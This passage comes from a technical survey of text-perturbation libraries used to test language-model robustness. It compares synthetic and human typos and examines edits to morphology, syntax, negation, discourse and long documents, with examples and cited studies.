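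Numbers need separate rules because an edit can change their value. The number edit in perturber changes "1000" to "1,000", which keeps the value for an English reader but changes how the digits break into tokens. A German reader would take the comma as a decimal point and read the number as one, and in Python the comma would separate two values. A program that adds commas must also skip years. A typo that turns "15" into "16" in a maths problem changes the correct answer, so Zhao and colleagues exclude digits and number words such as "three" and "million" from MulTypo, and concede that this makes the typos slightly less realistic. CheckList's number edit replaces one number with another, so it suits only tasks whose answer doesn't depend on the value.

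### Why libraries fill up with surface edits

Many libraries offer these edits largely because they are easy to program and fast to run. A typo function needs only a string of characters. A program that puts a sentence into the passive must find the verb, its subject and its object, which takes a parser (a program that analyses grammar), and parsers make mistakes. Even the rule Moradi and Samwald use to negate verbs depends on software that labels parts of speech, because "sells" has to become "does not sell". Tran measured a median of 23.8 microseconds per call for perturber's fixed-code edits, so editing 100,000 questions would take under three seconds. The median excludes edits that call a language model, which have to wait for the model's reply.

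Surface edits also rarely change the correct answer. Moradi and Samwald tested this by asking 20 participants to compare edited texts with the originals. One group of edits contained all the character edits, repeated words, changes of tense and errors in verb agreement. Participants judged 94% of these texts to be understandable and to have kept their meaning. The other group contained word deletions, WordNet synonyms, negations and shuffled word order. Of these texts, 39% were still meaningful with the same label, 12% needed a new label and 49% no longer made sense.

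The 94% may be too high, since participants saw the original next to each edited text, which makes typos easier to read. Still, the gap between the groups is wide, and synonym swaps are in the lower-scoring group. Unlike other edits that are easy to produce, they need checking. Moradi and Samwald needed about a minute to check one text by hand, so collecting 200 usable texts for one dataset would take more than three hours even if they rejected none.

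Fixed-code edits also have the advantage of repeatable output. Tran ran each of perturber's fixed-code edits 20 times with each of five seeds and got identical text every time. Identical output isn't guaranteed for the model-backed edits. This matters most when a group wants to repeat a test a year later and the model that generated the paraphrases is no longer available.

Repeatable edits are also easier to review. Under the instructions for NL-Augmenter, by Dhole and colleagues, each contributor should supply at least five pairs of original and edited text, so that an automatic test can detect when later changes break the code. This test is straightforward when the same input always gives the same output. A rewrite that turns a request into a hint would have many acceptable outputs, and someone would have to read each one. The organisers also preferred rule-based entries with high precision,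 meaning code that makes few bad edits even if it leaves many sentences alone. This favours edits with a clear rule, most of which change characters or words.

The workshop's procedure may have added to the imbalance. The organisers told newcomers to start by copying an existing transformation, and the sample command copied Butter Fingers, the typo generator. Everyone whose entry passed review became a co-author of the paper, so an easy edit earned the same credit as a difficult one. While submissions were open in 2021, the organisers wrote that contributions had so far concentrated on inflection, character changes and random noise, and asked for other kinds. In the final collection, lexical tags far outnumber character and word-form tags. If the tags are roughly right, later contributors turned from editing letters to editing words, but few went much beyond that.

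### Errors in real prompts

Typos are worth testing because they are easy to generate and people make them. In *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, 9% of free-form questions contained spelling errors. The chatbot had 96 users, and eight of them sent 83% of those questions, so the figure mostly reflects their habits.

Programmers also make mistakes in prompts they save and reuse. *PromptSet* (2024) is a collection of prompts from software projects. A spell checker found close to 28,000 apparent errors in it. Removing capitalised words and words with underscores, which were often names or code, left about 17,000. Two researchers checked 200 of these by hand and judged only 33% to 40% of them genuine. At that rate, about one prompt in eight contains a typo. Many of the prompts also begin or end with stray spaces, tabs or line breaks, which gives some support to perturber's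 padding edits.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the users in the tasks from 1,000 real English chatbot conversations. A rule-based grammar checker gave the real users an error rate of 9.17. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 scored about 2 to 3, even though their instructions mentioned that people make typos and are lazy about typing. GPT-5.2 came closer, with 9.91 or 6.52 depending on its persona.

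Two sets of messages can have similar averages even if their errors are spread differently. When Liu and colleagues compared how errors were spread across conversations, the GPT-5.2 version that scored 9.91 was still more than twice as far from the real users as UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. Test questions written by a language model may therefore have too few errors, or have them in the wrong places. Adding typos afterwards is a reasonable way to make up for some of this.

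The three studies measure different things, so their error rates aren't comparable. Errors are common enough to matter in all three, but most messages in the WhatsApp and programming data had no spelling errors.

### Synthetic typos against human ones

A library's typos are useful as evidence about real users only if they resemble the typos people make. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) compared synthetic and natural typos in 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages. For the synthetic version, a program gave each word a 25% chance of having one letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. For the natural version, three people retyped the displayed questions without seeing their own typing, so they couldn't correct themselves, and 51.6% of the questions had at least one changed character.

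The synthetic typos corrupted about 25% of the words, against about 9% in natural typing, and lowered the average score of four question-answering models by 11.1 points, against 2.4. The higher error rate explains part of the difference, but the drop was 4.6 times as large with 2.8 times as many corrupted words, so the human errors may also have been milder. The four models ranked in the same order on both versions. Synthetic typos could therefore help a tester choose between models, but they would badly overstate how much typing errors lower scores.

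The natural version's 51.6% is probably too high for ordinary use, because people normally see what they type and correct some of their mistakes. But it also leaves out mistakes by people who don't know how to spell a word, since the typists had the correct spelling in front of them.

Phonetic misspellings and missing letters are common in some human writing. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) analyzes about 40 German errors by hand. About 34% were phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", where the final letters sound alike. Another 32% were missing letters, as in "Babysiter". The study's own typo generators didn't directly capture either type, and no translation model trained only on synthetic noise did well on the human errors. Forty examples in one language can't establish exact proportions, but they show that keyboard slips are only part of the problem.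 Newer generators have partly caught up. For example, the realistic typos in perturber include dropped keys, confused vowels and phonetic slips.

Training experiments give more favourable results. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), each token had a 60% chance of staying clean during training and a 10% chance of receiving each of four kinds of artificial spelling noise. The resulting models were better than models trained without this noise at handling human errors, which came from corrections in French and German Wikipedia articles and in Czech essays. Ravichander and colleagues also found that synthetic noise in training helped with natural noise, though the gain for typing errors was under one point. These results are consistent with the German analysis, since a model can improve on human errors and still handle them badly.

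Researchers also disagree about what counts as natural. The two translation studies collected errors that people had made and inserted them into other sentences. Ravichander and colleagues use a similar method with Wikipedia's misspellings but call the result synthetic, because the errors no longer appear in their original context. This objection has some force, since a writer who types "thier" in a hurry may also drop a comma and skip a capital, and inserting one misspelling into a clean sentence loses that combination.

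Zhao and colleagues tested realism by asking people to judge sentences with typos from MulTypo and from a simpler generator that ignored keyboard layout. English readers judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.79 for the simpler generator. A third of the MulTypo sentences still looked artificial, perhaps partly because some had typos in 70% of their words. Language models also performed better on the MulTypo versions, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data contains similar typos. If so, random character noise makes a model look more fragile than it would be with real users.

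The choice of generator also matters for prompts. In *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) edited the translation instruction, not the text to be translated. They compared random letter changes with spelling errors based on documented mistakes by native speakers and learners. As the prompt moved further from the original wording, translation quality fell more consistently with the random changes (correlation 0.77) than with the realistic errors (0.49). Spelling errors still did more harm than simplified phrasing, which supports testing them. But choosing a different prompt usually mattered more than adding realistic errors to the same one.

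Differences in how heavily a generator edits the text can also distort comparisons between types of edit. Chan and colleagues applied random letter changes and synonym swaps to the input of the language model GPT-2, each at a strength of 5%. The letter changes altered the model's output about four times as much. But the 5% refers to letters for the letter changes and to words for the synonym swaps. If every letter has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error. A chart that shows both edits at "5%" therefore compares light synonym editing with much heavier letter editing.

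Synthetic speech produces too few errors, unlike the synthetic typos, which were too frequent. People increasingly dictate their questions, and the mistakes of recognition software tend to be real words instead of misspellings. In Ravichander and colleagues' *NoiseQA* tests, "What has a Lama determined to do?" came out as a question about a llama. TextAttack can imitate such mistakes by having one program read a text aloud and another transcribe it. In the *NoiseQA* tests, however, the transcription of an artificial voice got about 17% of words wrong, against 31% for human speakers.

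The argument that edits should reflect how real users write also supports edits that most libraries lack. Liu and colleagues found that real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while language models prompted to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The artificial users also revealed more about their plans, their past and the people around them. Typo generators cannot reproduce real users' tendency to leave more for the chatbot to work out.

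## Edits to word forms, sentence structure and negation

Of the six libraries compared earlier, only TextFlint, NL-Augmenter and perturber offer more than one edit to word forms, sentence structure or negation. Many of their edits change the meaning, suit only one task or leave the exact change to a language model.

### Which edits belong to which level

Morphology is the study of how words are built. Inflection gives a word the form its sentence requires, such as "sells" or "sold" for "sell". Derivation makes a new word, such as "unhappy" from "happy". An edit is morphological if it changes the form of a word but not the sentence structure.

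Syntax is how words combine into phrases and sentences. A syntactic edit changes that structure, as when "Anna sold the car" becomes "The car was sold by Anna".

Linguists often describe the meaning of a sentence, including what negation and quantity words such as "every" contribute, by its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) use this standard in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* and aim for edits that leave the truth conditions unchanged.

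Researchers use "syntactic" for different kinds of edits. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2023) measures syntactic robustness by replacing words with others of the same part of speech, which is meant to preserve the sentence's structure. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), syntactic edits may rearrange a sentence or replace phrases with similar ones, so a wrong diagnosis after such an edit could be due to the new order or the new words.

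### Tense, prefixes and endings

TextFlint can turn "He is studying NLP" into "He has studied NLP". Gui and colleagues say that this largely keeps the meaning, but the second sentence no longer means that he is studying now. When they discuss their human ratings, they group tense changes with misspellings and scanning errors as edits that add wrong information.

Changing a sentence's tense can also change the correct answer. In natural language inference, a model labels a pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice will be driving a car" does not contradict "Alice was playing piano". Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, wrote a program that makes such changes and relabels the pairs as neutral. RoBERTa-large,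 a language model from 2019, classified 93% of the original pairs correctly but only 5% of the edited ones.

Some of those errors may come from wrong labels. For example, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", whatever the tenses. Three experts checked a sample of 100 edited pairs. When an edit was meant to change the label, they agreed with the new label only 76% of the time. Wrong labels can't explain a score as low as 5%, but they show that testers can't treat tense as harmless.

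TextFlint's prefix edit changes "prefixed" to "transfixed" or "affixed". It suits only part-of-speech tagging because the new word usually has a different meaning. Gui and colleagues exclude prefixes such as "en-", which would turn the noun "danger" into the verb "endanger" and make its part-of-speech label wrong.

One NL-Augmenter transformation reduces each content word to its dictionary form and then picks another form at random. It turns "served as 33rd Premier" into "serve as 33rd Premiers", which reads like a learner's mistake, although some dialects allow verbs without a past ending. Another changes the tense of French verbs, but according to Dhole and colleagues, it handles only simple sentences with a pronoun as subject and misses subjects such as "les enfants" ("the children").

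The library's Spanish gender edit changes more word forms than any of the English edits. When it changes a male violinist to a female one, it also changes the articles, adjectives and participles that must agree with the noun. Because the sentence is then about a different person, the edit tests for gender bias more than for tolerance of new wording.

None of the three libraries has an entry that turns a verb into a noun, for example by changing "Anna sold the car" to "Anna's sale of the car". This rewording is common in formal English and often keeps the meaning.

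### How a program makes a passive

The passive is the textbook example of a structural edit. A program could apply it to "Anna sold the old car to Ben in Paris because she needed money" in six steps:

1. Parse the sentence to find the main verb ("sold"), its subject ("Anna") and its object ("the old car").
2. Check that the verb has an object and allows a passive.
3. Move the object to the front.
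4. Replace the verb with a form of "be" and a past participle. "Be" takes the tense of the old verb and agrees with the new subject, which gives "was sold".
5. Put the old subject after "by", changing a pronoun where necessary, so that "she" becomes "by her".
6. Put the remaining phrases back.

The passive version is "The old car was sold to Ben by Anna in Paris because she needed money." The input "Anna sold Ben the old car" has two objects that could become the subject of the passive. "Ben was sold the old car by Anna" is natural, but "The old car was sold Ben by Anna" is not, so the rules need to cover this case separately.

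Kostić and colleagues use a parser to find the parts of the main clause and rules to decide which edits apply. If several apply, the program picks one at random. Llama-3.3-70B then makes the edit, using a prompt that names the edit and the parts involved and tells it to leave embedded clauses unchanged. In one exam question, "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" becomes "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?", which keeps the meaning but is not how most examiners would write it.

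Li and colleagues rely on a detailed computer grammar of English. Their program translates a sentence into a formal description of its meaning, edits the description and uses the grammar to generate matching sentences. GPT-2 then chooses the most fluent candidate. The grammar blocks errors such as "Alice may will see Bob", but it can't block sentences that are grammatical but odd. Li and colleagues name passives as a particular problem, and one of their own examples is "Piano is being played by Alice."

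This approach leaves most sentences unedited. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for the inference task, the program found at least one edit for both sentences in 21% of the pairs. It produced passives for only 236 of about 10,000 pairs in one test portion, partly because both sentences of a pair had to have a passive. A score on those 236 pairs measures how a model handles sentences that a program can easily put into the passive, which are probably simpler than average.

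### Where the passive breaks down

Some sentences have no passive because the verb has no object, as in "Anna slept". Others have an object but still don't allow one. "The car cost 4,000 euros" can't become "4,000 euros were cost by the car", and "Anna hurt herself" can't become "Herself was hurt by Anna". A program that turns active sentences into passive ones needs a list of verbs like "cost" and a rule for words like "herself".

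Errors with idioms are harder to catch because the output is grammatical. "Ben kicked the bucket" means that he died, while "The bucket was kicked by Ben" means that he kicked an actual bucket. But "The beans were spilled" keeps the idiomatic meaning of "spill the beans", so a rule that skips every idiom would reject some good edits.

The most serious problem comes from words of quantity. "Everyone loves someone" most naturally says that each person loves some person, perhaps a different one in each case. Its passive, "Someone is loved by everyone", suggests a single person whom everyone loves. Logicians write the two readings with ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "there is":

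- ∀x ∃y Loves(x, y): for every person x, there is a person y whom x loves.
- ∃y ∀x Loves(x, y): there is a person y whom every person x loves.

Suppose the only people are Anna, Ben and Cara, and Anna loves only Ben, Ben loves only Cara, and Cara loves only Anna. The first reading is then true and the second false. The order of the two quantity words decides which has wider scope, meaning which one the other depends on. With some effort, readers can get either reading from either English sentence, so even careful annotators may disagree about whether this edit preserved the meaning.

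Negation causes the same problem. If 60 of 100 employees read a report and 40 did not, "Many employees didn't read the report" is true, provided 40 counts as many. But "The report wasn't read by many employees" most naturally means that few people read it, which is false. A program that turned the first sentence into the second by following all six steps correctly would still change the answer to a yes-or-no question about the report.

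### What the libraries offer for sentence structure

NL-Augmenter's exchange of optional phrases is the closest it comes to a rule-based edit that changes sentence structure but keeps the meaning. A model labels who did what, where, when and with whom. Fixed rules then swap some of the phrases, turning "Alex left for Delhi with his wife at 5 pm" into "Alex left for Delhi at 5 pm with his wife".

The library's "Yoda" edit moves part of the sentence to the front, as in "Much to learn, you still have". The contributor chose this word order because it is rare in English. The edit tests how well a model handles unusual text more than how well it handles the variety of ordinary grammar.

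A third transformation turns statements into yes-or-no questions. It parses the sentence and applies hand-written rules to turn "Anna sold the car" into something like "Did Anna sell the car?" A rule-based passive transformation would also need a parser and hand-written rules, so NL-Augmenter probably lacks one because nobody contributed it, not because it was technically impossible.

Swapping the subject and object is meant to change a sentence's meaning. "Anna thanked Ben" and "Ben thanked Anna" contain the same words but describe different events, so the pair is a good test of whether a model notices word order. But "Anna met Ben" and "Ben met Anna" describe the same meeting, so a tester who expects the answer to change would mark a correct model wrong.

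TextFlint mostly adds or removes optional parts of a sentence. It can put an adverb before the verb. Whether this works depends on the adverb, although Gui and colleagues claim that it works regardless of structure or meaning. "Anna quietly sold the car" still reports a sale, but "Anna almost sold the car" does not. TextFlint's clause edit changes "He loves NLP" to "He, who was born in China, loves NLP", which adds a claim.

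Deleting an optional phrase is usually safer, because "Anna sold the car in Paris" implies "Anna sold the car". This implication fails under negation, since "Anna did not sell the car in Paris" can be true if she sold it in Rome. NL-Augmenter's documentation contains an example of this error, produced by a summarising edit that reduces sentences to subject, verb and object. The input includes the claim that *Stillwater* is not a 2010 American dark fantasy film, and the output is "Stillwater !is film", where the exclamation mark stands for "not". The edit changes the claim that *Stillwater* is not one type of film into the claim that it is not a film at all.

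### Constructions without an entry of their own

The table below lists seven common constructions and any coverage of them in the descriptions of NL-Augmenter's 117 transformations, perturber's catalogue and the TextFlint edits that Gui and colleagues describe. "None" means no entry names the construction or gives a rule for it. A paraphrasing model might still produce any of these constructions by chance.

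| Construction | Example | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The car was sold by Anna. | an option within one model-backed edit in perturber |
| Relative clause | Anna, who needed money, sold the car. | TextFlint inserts one, for a single task |
| Cleft | It was Anna who sold the car. | none |
| Extraposition | "That Anna sold it surprised Ben" becomes "It surprised Ben that Anna sold it" | none |
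| Ellipsis | Anna sold a car and Ben a bicycle. | none |
| Scope in coordination | "old cars and bicycles" becomes "bicycles and old cars" | none |
| Quantifiers | "Not every car was sold" becomes "At least one car was not sold" | none |

The table omits TextAttack, nlpaug and AugLy, which have no structural edits.

The libraries lack clefts and extraposition, even though researchers have automated both elsewhere. Kostić and colleagues include extraposition in their program. Li and colleagues turn "Alice saw Bob" into the cleft "It is Alice who saw Bob" by adding a "be" to the formal description of the sentence's meaning and linking it to Alice. RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 92% to 85% when both sentences of a pair became clefts. Experts agreed with the labels for 92% of the edits that should have kept the answer, so faulty edits could account for a drop of that size.

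The meaning of a relative clause can depend on commas. "The cars, which were old, sold quickly" means that all the cars were old. Without the commas, it means that only the old ones sold quickly. TextFlint's edit that removes punctuation could therefore change the meaning of a sentence, although the library treats it as a change that readers barely notice.

Ellipsis leaves out words that the reader can fill in. In gapping, a type of ellipsis, the second verb is missing, as in "Anna sold a car and Ben a bicycle". NL-Augmenter's documentation includes a sentence about gapping, with the example "Paul likes coffee and Mary tea", but uses it only to demonstrate typos. The Butter Fingers example misspells "coffee" and leaves the grammar unchanged.

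Restoring the missing words would sometimes require a guess, because "Anna trusts Ben more than Cara" can mean "more than Cara does" or "more than she trusts Cara". Coordination has similar ambiguities. The bicycles in "old cars and bicycles" may or may not be old, but reordering the phrase as "bicycles and old cars" makes only the cars old. Unless the context resolves the ambiguity, these edits may change the meaning.

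### Adding and removing "not"

Most negation edits reverse a claim. TextFlint turns "John lives in Ireland" into "John doesn't live in Ireland", and Gui and colleagues recommend the edit for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and parsing, where the truth of the sentence doesn't matter. They say the edit preserves the sentence's structure, but it adds an auxiliary verb and a negation, so the correct parse must include two more words.

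One NL-Augmenter edit deletes "not" after auxiliary verbs, and another changes negative words in one of two similar sentences. A third adds a negation to deny a causal link, or turns "may" into "will" to strengthen one. All three usually change the correct answer.

Supplying a new correct answer after negating a question can be difficult. For example, the multiple-choice question "Which is a renewable resource?" might have four options, one of them correct. Changing it to "Which is *not* a renewable resource?" makes the other three options correct, so the item no longer works.

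In longer sentences, it may be unclear what "not" negates. "Anna did not sell the old car to Ben in Paris because she needed money" could mean that there was no sale, or that she sold Ben the car for another reason. The answer to "Who bought the car?" is nobody on the first reading and Ben on the second.

Restating a claim with two negatives often weakens it. A person can't be both happy and unhappy, but can be neither. Suppose that mood runs from −5 to 5, "happy" means above 2 and "unhappy" means below −2. "Not unhappy" then covers everything from −2 upwards, so it's true of every happy person and also of people from −2 to 2, who are neither happy nor unhappy.

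When a pair of opposites has no middle ground, negating one is equivalent to asserting the other. A whole number that isn't odd must be even, and a person who isn't under 18 must be at least 18. A library could build exact restatements from a list of such pairs, but none of the three has a fixed-code edit that does this.

TextFlint's double denial turns "I love NLP" into "I don't hate NLP". The second sentence is weaker, since it is also true of someone who has no opinion about NLP, although Gui and colleagues say that the edit preserves the meaning. The edit may keep the label if a review can only be positive or negative, but not if "neutral" is an option. Human raters gave the edited texts about the same scores as the originals for plausibility (3.37 against 3.26 out of 5) and grammar (3.49 against 3.59), but they weren't asked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

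One NL-Augmenter edit has a more basic flaw. It replaces an even number of adjectives or adverbs with their antonyms, on the assumption that each pair of reversals restores the original meaning. In the example, Steve goes from being able to recommend films about "beautiful minds" to being unable to recommend films about "ugly minds". The second change doesn't undo the first, because one concerns Steve's ability and the other the minds. Two negations cancel only when one applies to the other, as in "It is not true that Anna did not sell the car."

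In perturber, a language model is told to restate the text using negations or double negatives while keeping its meaning. The result may be an exact restatement or only an approximate one, such as "not unhappy". Tran gives no separate figure for how often this entry succeeds. Otmakhova and colleagues test negation separately from switches between active and passive voice, which makes it easier to see which is difficult for a model.

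### Paraphrase and back-translation

Since named structural edits are rare, testers might rely on free paraphrase to cover grammar. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back again, which usually changes it. NL-Augmenter can do this through German, any of 100 languages, or a chain of several. Paraphrasing models rewrite the text directly.

These methods do change sentence structure. NL-Augmenter's documentation applies back-translation to this sentence:

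*Andrew finally returned the French book to Chris that I bought last week.*

The output is:

*Andrew eventually gave Chris the French book I bought last week.*

"Finally" has become "eventually", and "returned" has become "gave", which loses the information that Chris had the book before. "Chris" is now an object without a preposition. The relative clause has moved next to "book" and lost its "that". If a model answers a question about the second version incorrectly, any of these changes could be responsible.

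Other paraphrases barely change the sentence structure. Tran's example of a free paraphrase begins "The swift brown fox leaps" where the original has "The quick brown fox jumps". Both changes are synonym swaps, so this output shouldn't count as a test of grammar. Tran calls the entry "confounded" because rewording can also improve a model's accuracy. A clearer wording may make the question easier and hide the effect of an unfamiliar structure.

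Some tools try to force a change of sentence structure. ProtAugment, a paraphrasing method in NL-Augmenter, can forbid the output from reusing any two-word sequence in the input. Dhole and colleagues describe this as making the model restructure the sentence, but swapping in a few synonyms can satisfy the rule. "Anna flogged the ancient car" has the same structure as "Anna sold the old car" but shares no two-word sequence with it. The passive "The old car was sold by Anna" does change the structure, but it breaks the rule because it repeats "the old" and "old car".

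perturber asks a model for a structural rewrite that keeps the wording, which at least separates grammar from vocabulary. The model may change the order of clauses or switch between active and passive, depending on the sentence. A tester who gets back 1,000 rewrites doesn't know how many are passives. If the model's score drops by two points, the drop could come entirely from a handful of awkward passives or be spread evenly over every kind of change.

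More controlled methods set the intended structure before generating text. One NL-Augmenter entry lists several possible reorderings of a sentence, then generates a paraphrase for each. It returns nothing for inputs longer than one sentence. OpenAttack specifies the structure with ten grammatical templates. In the program by Kostić and colleagues, rules choose a named edit before the language model writes anything, so a tester could report passives separately from extraposition. Someone still has to check that the model followed the instruction.

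For free paraphrases, a tester can reconstruct part of the record of changes by parsing both texts and comparing their voice, clause order and number of clauses. This would show that back-translation had moved the relative clause in the sentence about Andrew, but not that "gave" had lost the meaning of "returned". Parsing errors in the original would also make the comparison list changes that never happened.

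## Edits to the links between sentences and to long documents

Nearly all the edits covered so far change one sentence at a time. Dhole and colleagues say that most of NL-Augmenter's transformations paraphrase single sentences, and TextAttack, nlpaug and AugLy have no edits that target the links between sentences. A model can interpret each sentence correctly on its own and still misidentify who "she" refers to or which event came first.

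### What makes an edit a discourse edit

Discourse is the structure that joins sentences into a text. It includes the order of the sentences and the connectives between them, such as "because" and "however". It also includes reference chains, which are series of expressions for the same person or thing ("Anna", "she", "the seller"), and topic structure, which is what each stretch of text is about. The table shows an edit to each part of this passage:

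*Anna sold her old car to Ben. She needed money. He drove it to Paris.*

| Part of discourse | The passage after the edit |
|---|---|
| Order | Anna needed money. She sold her old car to Ben. He drove it to Paris. |
| Connectives | Anna sold her old car to Ben because she needed money. Then he drove it to Paris. |
| Reference chains | Anna sold her old car to Ben. She needed money. The buyer drove the car to Paris. |
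| Topic structure | Anna's old car now belongs to Ben, who drove it to Paris. She sold it because she needed money. |

Changing "do not" to "don't" in all 500 sentences of a report is still a local edit, because a checker can judge each change from one sentence. Replacing "he" with "the buyer" is a discourse edit, because the checker also needs the sentence about the sale to tell whether "he" is the buyer.

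### Connectives, shuffled sentences and added text

NL-Augmenter replaces connectives using the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles in which annotators labelled the relation each connective expresses. The code links a connective to a relation if at least half of the connective's uses express that relation, then swaps in another connective linked to the same relation. Up to half of a connective's uses can therefore express a different relation.

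In the documentation's own example, a price has fallen 13% "since July", and the edit wrongly changes this to "inasmuch as July". "Since" can mean "because", but here it gives a starting date and doesn't link two clauses. Even a correct swap may need more than a new word. "Because" introduces a cause and "so" introduces a result. Replacing one with the other therefore also means exchanging the clauses.

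The library's sentence reordering shuffles a text at random. Before that, it replaces pronouns with the names or nouns they stand for, a step called coreference resolution. Consider this passage:

*Anna sold her old car to Ben. She then bought a bicycle. Two weeks later it broke down.*

If the program resolves every pronoun correctly, one possible shuffle is:

*Two weeks later the bicycle broke down. Anna sold Anna's old car to Ben. Anna then bought a bicycle.*

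The bicycle now seems to break down before Anna buys it, and "two weeks later" has nothing to refer back to. If the program takes "it" to mean the car, the wrong thing also breaks down in the new passage. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that resolving pronouns isn't always enough, and mention stories and sentences with omitted words as difficult cases.

Other NL-Augmenter entries add text around the original:

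- One asks GPT-2 to continue the text by up to 75 tokens, which may contradict what came before.
- One joins a sentence to an earlier sentence from the same dataset.
- One builds a nonsense sentence from random words in a question and its passage, and places it before or after the passage.
- One repeats the whole passage before the question.

Dhole and colleagues say that repeating the passage should not change the result. This holds for "Who bought the car?" but not for "How often does the passage mention Anna?", where the correct answer doubles.

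TextFlint shuffles, repeats, deletes and inserts sentences, though Gui and colleagues class the shuffling as pragmatics. These edits are for coreference resolution, the task of finding expressions that refer to the same thing, so they can damage the links the model has to find. If the program deletes the first sentence of the passage about Paris, "she" and "he" no longer refer to anyone in the text.

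Two more TextFlint edits work on longer inputs. One moves the answer to a different position in a reading passage. The other joins several texts into one for a task in which the model finds names. Human raters gave the joined texts a plausibility score of 3.54 out of 5, down from 4.14 before the edit, while the grammar score barely changed, from 3.84 to 3.81. A grammar check would have missed the problem because each sentence was fine but the sentences no longer followed logically from one another.

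FLUKE also tests changes to discourse markers.

### What a long-context edit changes

The effect of a long-context edit depends on parts of a document that lie far apart. *HiCaM* (2025), a method for rewriting long texts on request, follows the principle that a change must spread to all logically connected content. For example, if a writer removes a friendship from chapter one, any conversations in chapter nine that depend on it must change too.

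None of the six libraries compared earlier has an entry for any of these three edits:

- **Renaming a person throughout fifty pages.** "Anna Weber" may also appear as "Ms Weber", "A. W." or part of an email address, and the text may mention another Anna.
- **Moving a definition after its first use.** A contract might define "completion date" on page 2 and rely on it on page 30. If the definition moves to page 40, the contract still means the same, but the reader has to connect the two in the opposite direction.
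- **Changing an early fact that a later one depends on.** A report might give Anna's salary as €3,000 a month on page 4 and €36,000 a year on page 45. If the monthly figure becomes €3,200, the yearly figure must become €38,400, or the report contradicts itself.

Some libraries cover parts of these edits. NL-Augmenter can replace a person's name, and one version makes the same replacement in a paired reference text, but the documentation shows both on single sentences. A 2022 study cited in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tested renaming on reading-comprehension models. A program would need a record of every place a person appears to rename them over fifty pages. *HiCaM* builds something similar, a tree of summaries organised by character or other entity.

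### Why scattered edits test long documents poorly

A tester might instead apply a typo generator to a long document. Suppose the document has 100,000 words, the generator edits each word with a probability of 1%, and the answer to a question is in one passage of 20 words. The expected numbers of edits are:

- whole document: 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000
- answer passage: 20 × 0.01 = 0.2

On average, 999.8 of the 1,000 edits fall outside the answer passage. The chance that the passage receives at least one edit is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so about 164 of 200 such documents would have an unedited answer passage.

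If the model's score falls, the main cause is probably the noise elsewhere in the document, which adds tokens and makes the passage harder to find. If the score stays the same, the tester has learned little about how the model reads a damaged answer passage. Raising the edit rate doesn't solve this, because the generator would have to change about 11% of all words, or some 11,000, to give the passage a 90% chance of at least one edit.

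A better design edits the answer passage in one version and an unrelated passage of the same length in another. The difference between the two scores shows how much the location of the edit matters. For a question that depends on two distant passages, the tester could edit the first, the second, both or neither. Both tests require the locations of the passages, which a typo function that receives only a string doesn't have.

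### Distractors and the position of evidence

Several recent experiments change the text around the evidence instead of the evidence itself. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tests a model that reads a text once and outputs a decision without writing an answer. The paper places 0, 100, 300 or 800 tokens of irrelevant text (distractors) before, around or after the evidence.

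The kind of distractor strongly affected accuracy, so the number of added words alone doesn't show how hard a distractor test is. The model's accuracy was 57% with 800 tokens of encyclopedia sentences and 42% with 800 tokens of examples from other tasks, which looked like the model's usual inputs. On questions about whether a text was positive or negative, 300 tokens of neutral examples lowered accuracy from 100% to 84%, and from 100% to 45% for a version trained further on short inputs. At 800 tokens, these inputs are only about a page or two long.

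*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) inserts a growing number of distractor documents between two documents that a model must combine to answer a question. For example, one document might say that Anna founded a company and the other that she was born in Portugal, and the question asks for the founder's country of birth. Distractors on a similar topic to the first document lowered scores more than random ones, and changing the order of the documents lowered scores further. This comes close to a long-context edit, because the model has to connect facts that the edit moved apart.

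*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports the largest drop in performance when unrelated chat history was placed after the question. The model then tended to answer only the last message. A person might do the same, since people usually expect a reply to their latest message. The edit left every sentence intact but made it unclear which question to answer, so the drop doesn't show only that the model lost track of a long text.

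Replacing evidence carries a similar risk, because a question becomes unanswerable from the text if the replaced piece held a necessary fact. Shuffling the evidence keeps all the facts. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) tested both edits on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several pieces of evidence. The paper's prompting method beat a rival by 3.1% in exactly correct answers when one piece was replaced with unrelated content, and by 8.9% when the pieces were shuffled.

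### Reordered premises

Logic puzzles are the easiest place to reorder sentences safely, because the order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them. For example, take these three:

1. Anna sells the car.
2. If Anna sells the car, Ben buys it.
3. If Ben buys the car, he drives to Paris.

Reordering the premises of an argument doesn't change what follows from them. But according to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models' performance dropped by over 30% when the premises did not follow the order of the reasoning steps. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) notes that changes to word order affect models comparatively little, and trains models on logically equivalent reorderings. If that contrast holds, a model's tolerance of shuffled words is poor evidence that it will tolerate shuffled premises.

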